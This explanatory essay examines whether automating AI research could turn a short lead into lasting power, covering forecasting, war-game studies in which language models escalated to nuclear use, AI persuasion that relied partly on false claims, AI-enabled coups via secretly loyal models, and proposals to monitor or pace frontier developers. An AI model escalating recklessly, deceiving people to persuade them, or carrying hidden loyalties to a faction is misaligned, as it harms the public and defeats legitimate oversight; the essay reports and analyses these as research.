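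Their figures imply that the submarines will retire in about 2080. Research at ten times the old pace would reach the level expected for 2080 by 2035. At three times the pace it would take until about 2047, and at twice the pace until 2055. Even these much smaller accelerations would overtake the submarines during their service, though they would leave the navy more time to respond.

None of this could happen unless thinking were the main constraint on sensing research. Generous and colleagues list undersea detection and codebreaking among the problems whose solutions are easy to check. They estimate that a team of six experts might produce one promising codebreaking idea a year for about a million dollars, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. That comparison might hold for software that picks out a submarine in existing recordings. But researchers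 have to test a new sensor at sea, and recordings of a rival's missile submarines are scarce because their crews work hard to avoid being recorded. If sea trials took up half the research time, Amdahl's law implies that speeding up the rest could at most double the pace of research.

Finding the submarine also requires a signal that a sensor can detect from far away. One candidate is the disturbance a metal hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to it but need intense cooling. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. The disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so even without background noise, a sensor a thousand times as sensitive would detect the same hull only ten times as far away. If that gave each sensor a range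 of 10 kilometres, covering a patrol area of 5 million square kilometres would take about 16,000 sensors. One side would have to build, place and maintain them while the other tried to destroy them.

An attacker would have to find every submarine, because any that survived could retaliate. If five were at sea and the attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of locating each, the chance of locating all five would be 59 per cent. The attacker would also have to destroy them almost simultaneously and deal with any missiles on land.

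Finally, the defender would have to fail to adapt. A navy could use the same AI to design decoys or quieter hulls, but adaptation is slow. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They recommend preparing many different means of retaliation, so that one discovery could not defeat them all.

It seems unlikely that all these conditions will hold by 2040. The example is more persuasive as a warning about planning, since governments buy weapons to use for fifty years on the assumption that science will keep to its usual pace. OpenAI has an interest in portraying AI as important to national security. Jason Pruet helped write both papers, so neither independently supports the other. The OpenAI paper acknowledges that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. It also quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who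 compares armed forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut, because he thinks the military effect of AI depends mainly on whether they can absorb it.

### Planning ahead and forecasting events

Pruet and colleagues argue that planning further ahead than an opponent could bring a sudden advantage. Some moves look good at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. An army might easily capture a port, for example, and find six decisions later that it cannot supply the troops there without exposing its convoys. A commander who can reliably think six decisions ahead will avoid the port, but one who can think only five ahead may not. A small improvement in planning could let one side set many traps that the other cannot see.

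How far ahead anybody can plan depends on how reliable each step of the forecast is. A planner who is right about each step 90 per cent of the time has less than an even chance of being right about seven in a row. At 95 per cent, the chance falls below even at 14 steps, and at 99 per cent it does so at 69. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles how far ahead the planner can forecast, which supports the argument that greater intelligence wins wars and political contests. But a chess program can plan deeply because it has the rules and the position of every piece. Nobody knows how reliable a single step can be in war, where a storm or a general's quarrel with a minister may change the outcome.

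In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, because so much of the remaining error is chance. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, reported that superforecasters (people with exceptional records) were still ahead of every language model. The test uses the Brier score, which for each question is

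(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101. Very roughly, that is the difference between being right about 91 per cent of the time and about 89 per cent, for a forecaster who knows how reliable each answer is. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and the institute's own extrapolation had AI drawing level around the end of 2026. Pruet and colleagues already considered AI comparable to experts in February.

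Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not go far beyond the best human forecasters, so matching those forecasters would not refute the prediction. It would still be useful, because a foreign ministry could ask an AI system ten thousand questions a day but could ask a panel of superforecasters only a few. However, most test questions are about events that do not depend on the forecast, whereas a rival that learns the ministry expects an attack in spring can attack in winter instead.

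### Decisions in a crisis

Faster decisions help most when acting on them is also fast. If a headquarters takes two hours to choose a response and its ships need six hours to carry it out, an instant choice cuts the total from eight hours to six. An air-defence battery facing a drone swarm has only seconds to choose and fire, so an instant choice could save it. In a nuclear crisis, more time to deliberate may help more than speed. Several of President Kennedy's advisers initially favoured air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Kennedy settled on a blockade only after days of discussion.

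Researchers have begun to study how language models behave in such crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive.

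*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a more elaborate experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose choice it had changed.

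At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

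Better forecasting did not reliably lead to wins. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 predicted its opponents' moves more accurately than Gemini, but it lost all four of its games against the other models because they learned that it would not escalate. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, Claude had almost won when it mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won immediately. There were few games, and those with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain GPT-5.2's better results.

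Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got a very different result in August by asking models single questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent.

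Part of the gap between 2 per cent of answers and 95 per cent of games arises because each game involves many decisions. An average game in Payne's experiment had about 31, counting both sides. If each carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, which gave Payne's models a rival to beat, a leader's personality to act out and a long list of nuclear options. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, while the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark.

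The result depends so much on the set-up that it is weak evidence about real governments. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". Every game had to produce a winner, whereas real crises often end in a compromise that both sides can call a success. The models had no cities to lose, no generals who might refuse an order and no allies to consult. Neither experiment gave people the same task, so neither can show that a human leader would have done better. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

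The experiments are better evidence about AI as an adviser, which is the role it is more likely to have. In the benchmark, a model asked each escalation question five times gave the same answer every time to only 43 per cent of them. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some occasions and something milder on others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Answers also varied by country. Averaged across models, 31 per cent were nuclear when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in how states would fight.

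### Persuading people

Wars and elections also depend on what large numbers of people are willing to support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. The conversations averaged about nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

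The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a scale of agreement, which does not mean that 9.4 per cent of people changed sides. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

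Automated AI research might increase these effects, but the study gives little reason to expect that larger models alone would be overwhelmingly persuasive. Ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Packing the conversation with factual claims helped most, but the models that did this also made more false claims. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

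A lead in persuasion might not last either. The researchers trained another model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among replies from a small, freely downloadable model. The small model was then at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a government with the best AI could soon face opponents whose cheaper models were nearly as persuasive.

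Changing an opinion is also different from getting somebody to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and donate money. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed. AI may therefore be better at mobilising a movement's supporters than at converting its opponents. But signing a petition is easy, so the result may not apply to joining a strike or defying a government.

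Participants in both studies were paid to take part, but a real campaign would first have to get voters' attention. If ten million people voted and a candidate was 100,000 votes behind, slightly more than 50,000 of the opponent's voters would have to switch to change the result. If one conversation in twenty changed a vote, the campaign would need about a million conversations, each with someone willing to argue about politics with an AI for nine minutes.

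The influence campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 had this difficulty. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives ran with local staff, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published was the staff's own research. The operatives also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents.

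Their most successful effort relied on an old-fashioned deception. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist, because his movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Polish outlet reported on one of the events, and in response a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had yet found. But the operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and sometimes claimed credit in them for events they had not caused.

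The Iranian operation made more use of AI to reach the public. It invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in small outlets around the world. A researcher at Clemson University told NPR that a few years ago a similar operation would have struggled to write convincingly enough. The operation's AI-written social media comments appeared to draw little attention. OpenAI had also reported in August on an elaborate Russian think tank that seems to have reached relatively few people. In these cases, the size of the audience depended more on whether a trusted outlet or public figure passed the message on than on how much text AI could produce.

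These failures are less reassuring about a government or company that controlled a popular chatbot. It would already have an audience in the people who bring the chatbot their questions. By February 2026, about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, according to Pruet and colleagues. A slight slant in the answers could reach far more people than any network of fake accounts, though journalists and rival companies could test for it by asking the same questions.

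### What intelligence cannot supply

Sceptics doubt that any amount of intelligence would guarantee success in these contests, partly because some information is hidden. Computer programs have beaten the best poker players since 2017 without seeing their opponents' cards, but poker has fixed rules and a program can practise millions of hands. A war between two particular countries may happen only once. AI might still uncover some secrets without spying, by working them out independently. Pruet and colleagues point out that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but outsiders then invented it themselves. AI could not uncover a decision that a president has not yet made.

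Opponents also adapt. British codebreakers were reading German submarine messages in 1941, which let the Allies steer convoys away from danger. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to its Enigma cipher machines in the Atlantic, and the codebreakers lost access for about ten months. They were as skilled as before, and the Germans did not know that the Allies had broken the code. Even when the codebreakers could read the messages, the Allies needed escort ships and aircraft to act on them, just as an army needs fuel to carry out a brilliant plan.

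The main reply is that small advantages could add up, so AI would not need one brilliant plan. A war involves thousands of choices about repairs, routes, targets and supplies, and AI could have a slight edge in each. The table shows the chance of winning more than half of a series of equal, independent contests.

| Number of contests | 51 per cent chance in each | 55 per cent chance in each |
|---|---|---|
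| 5 | 52 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 101 | 58 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 1,001 | 74 per cent | More than 99.9 per cent |
| 10,001 | 98 per cent | Almost certain |

Advantages in battle can also compound, because each loss leaves fewer people to fight back. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that when everyone on each side can fire at everyone on the other, a force's strength is

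effectiveness × number²

Under Lanchester's equations, if two forces of equal size fight to the end and one is 20 per cent more effective, it finishes with about 41 per cent of its soldiers and the other with none. But it is hard for skill to make up for numbers, since under the same equations a force half the size of its opponent has to be four times as effective to match it. Real armies retreat, hide and bring up reserves, so few battles follow the equations closely.

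The reply is strongest for work that armies repeat often and can learn from quickly, such as maintaining aircraft or jamming drones. It is weaker for the few choices on which a whole war may depend. With only five contests, a 55 per cent chance of winning each gives little better than even odds overall. If a government wrongly assumes that an ally will join in, thousands of otherwise good decisions about supplies will depend on the same mistake, so the contests in the table are no longer independent.

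The need for human consent is the hardest of these limits to overcome by calculation. A government can order its army to follow an AI system's plan, but it needs allies to open their ports, voters to accept the losses and expense, and eventually the enemy to agree to stop fighting. Persuasion might win some of that consent. But the enemy's leaders will have AI advisers too, and may prefer a long war to the terms on offer even if both sides' systems predict the same likely winner.

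## Whether a short lead becomes lasting power

Two sides in a war will have AI advisers of similar quality only if they are at about the same stage of AI development. A company or state that automated AI research months before anyone else could be far ahead for a while. Chan and colleagues argue that the usual checks on power, within and between states and companies, work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. But rivals would keep developing their own AI, so a lead of a few months would matter in the long run only if the leader used it to do something that rivals could not reverse after catching up.

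### What six months could be worth

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at today's pace. The rival is half a year of progress behind, so it has a somewhat weaker model. If the leader has automated its research and now improves ten times as fast, the same six months bring

0.5 years × 10 = 5 years

of progress at today's pace. That is more time than separates GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first version of ChatGPT, from the models that settled famous mathematical problems in 2026.

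If the rival automates its own research six months after the leader and speeds up by the same factor, it will still reach each level of ability six months after the leader did, but the difference in their abilities at any given moment will have grown. The tenfold pace would take time to build up, about 17 months in Chan and colleagues' worked example. Over that period, the leader's advantage in software efficiency over a rival that stayed six months behind would grow from about 2.5-fold to about 50-fold.

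Much of what a leader might want takes longer than six months to build. Even if the number of factories and robots doubled every year, it would grow by only 41 per cent in six months. A leader in a hurry would therefore rely mostly on digital methods, such as disabling a rival's data centres, stealing its research or manipulating its officials.

People who expect every other field to follow soon after AI research have the most reason to fear a short lead. If each field has its own limits, a five-year lead in AI might produce weapon designs that rivals could copy before anyone had built many of the weapons. If wide use matters more than being first, a large economy that adopts AI quickly might overtake the country that first automated research.

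### How rivals catch up

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four months. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would amount to 40 months of progress at today's pace. The estimate covers only released models, so a company that used its best system privately for three months before selling it would be about seven months ahead of open models.

Followers catch up partly by copying. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But distillation requires access to the model, so if a company kept its best system for its own research, outsiders would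 have to steal the model or work out its methods themselves.

Followers also need chips. After full automation, a rival that knew all the leader's methods but had a tenth of its chips could run only a tenth as many automated researchers. Until recently, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

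The rule could lengthen an American lead considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. This is a worst-case forecast, since the government can still grant licences and some companies may find ways round the rule.

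### Whether rivals would wait

A rival that expected to lose for good might attack instead of trying to catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would see another state's bid for dominance through AI as a threat to their survival, whether the bid succeeded or the state lost control of its AI. They would therefore sabotage it, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter each major power from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the major powers' position.

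Faster research is much harder to detect than a missile launch. A company could automate its research on processors it already owns, so satellite images would show no new buildings. If a rival took three months to notice a tenfold acceleration and prepare a response, the leader would have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. It could have used that progress to strengthen its cyber defences, and stored its algorithms where a strike on a data centre wouldn't reach them.

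Supporters of the theory can answer that sabotage only has to cause delay. The largest data centres are hard to hide, staff can leak information, and a leader that lost half its processors would lose half its automated researchers even if it kept every algorithm. This answer is reasonable if the rival acts early, but it would then be acting on weaker evidence, which makes an attack over a false alarm more likely. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research, and make that decision clear. Chip controls add to the danger, because a country that cannot catch up has more reason to attack.

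### Whether a small group could take over a state

Foreign sabotage would do little against people who seized power within the leading state. A coup usually needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse to take part. In August 1991, an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. A head of state could insist on military AI systems that obeyed nobody else. A company executive could secretly train a model to be loyal to the executive, and the model could pass that loyalty on as it helped to build its successors. A few people could also keep exclusive access to systems that were exceptionally good at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

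Armies and ministries are cautious and may take decades to replace most of their staff, but Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup plotter would not need to replace most of them. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene, so a small automated force might be enough. Fear of a foreign rival could also push a government to automate its forces before checking whom they would obey.

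If the reply is right, a coup is plausible well before the army is fully automated, but the plotters would still need the other forces to stand aside. Competition between AI companies also offers some protection, because while several companies have similar models, a parliament or court can use one company's model to look for hidden loyalties in another's. If one company were five years of progress ahead, its rivals' models might not be good enough to find them.

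### Proposals to watch or slow the leader

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prioritize visibility, constraint and preparation. Visibility matters because a company could automate its research without outsiders knowing, and current reporting laws either do not adequately cover such internal use or do not specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to governments and auditors, and perhaps inspectors stationed inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

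Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider constraining AI research by limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, and by developing ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. To prepare, they suggest emergency plans and legal safeguards on how governments themselves use AI. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed power to slow research by restraining every company except its favourite. That would give the favoured company the kind of exclusive lead that makes a coup easier.

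Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking compliance would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that cheated could take the lead. Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but adds that the verification systems took decades to build.

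Anthropic has since taken some smaller steps on its own. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which has a precedent in bank supervision. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

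Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation absurdly short. Even over six generations, the waits would add up to only 84 days. But a fixed wait slows a fast feedback loop more than a slow one. Fourteen days would add about 15 per cent to a generation that took three months, and would make a nine-day generation take about two and a half times as long. Both figures are upper limits, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait.

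OpenAI's proposal sets limits on ability instead of time. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had met a specific milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A METR researcher quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase* prefers a limit on loss to one on compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

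Developers would have to agree quickly. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall by 0.03 in about ten weeks, compared with 16 months at the earlier rate.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work with other companies on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Lorica reports that he worries a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure and which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods.

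Those unused methods could make the limit dangerous to lift or break. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the methods could leak or be stolen, and that a company that broke the limit could very quickly get to where it would have been without it. If research continued at ten times today's pace during a six-month limit, companies might store up as much as five years of progress at today's pace, though they could not test all of it without large training runs.

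Companies could also cheat. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that occur. Auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as one part of a broader system.

The six American companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 agreed to much less. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

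These promises are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors also have no deadline. If AI research moved at ten times today's pace, a three-month audit would describe systems that were out of date by the equivalent of 30 months of progress at today's pace.

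The proposals rest on different assumptions about how far gains in AI research would spread. The table matches each proposal with the assumption that best fits its terms and its supporters' reasoning.

| Proposal | View of spillover it fits best | Likely effect on a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' three priorities | Each field has its own limits, so threats may develop faster than defences | Reveals the lead, and limits its growth if governments act |
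| Anthropic's joint slowdown | Each field has its own limits, so institutions need time to catch up with AI | A full pause would preserve it but stop it growing |
| OpenAI's common limits | Every field soon follows, because better prediction improves many abilities at once | Lets rivals catch up to the same limit |
| The White House Accord | Wide use matters more, so effects come slowly enough for ordinary audits | Leaves it unchanged |

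### Who gains when the leader slows down

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic accepts this argument and says a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A developer with a six-month lead would lose all of it by pausing for six months, and might then have little influence over how the new leader behaved.

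However, the leader could pause for a total of 84 days and still be about three months ahead. Rivals that depend on copying would also slow down once they had nothing new to copy. The case against pausing is therefore strongest when the pause is long and the nearest rival does its own research.

It also assumes that the leader is the careful one, which any leader has an interest in believing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and observes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Evaluators inside several companies could compare the companies' precautions, so that governments would not have to rely on the leader's own claims.

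A law that slowed every American company equally would leave foreign developers as the main worry. Chip controls would then partly determine how long the law could safely delay American companies. If the November rule really doubled the time between Moonshot's major releases, those companies could slow down considerably and still stay ahead of Moonshot.
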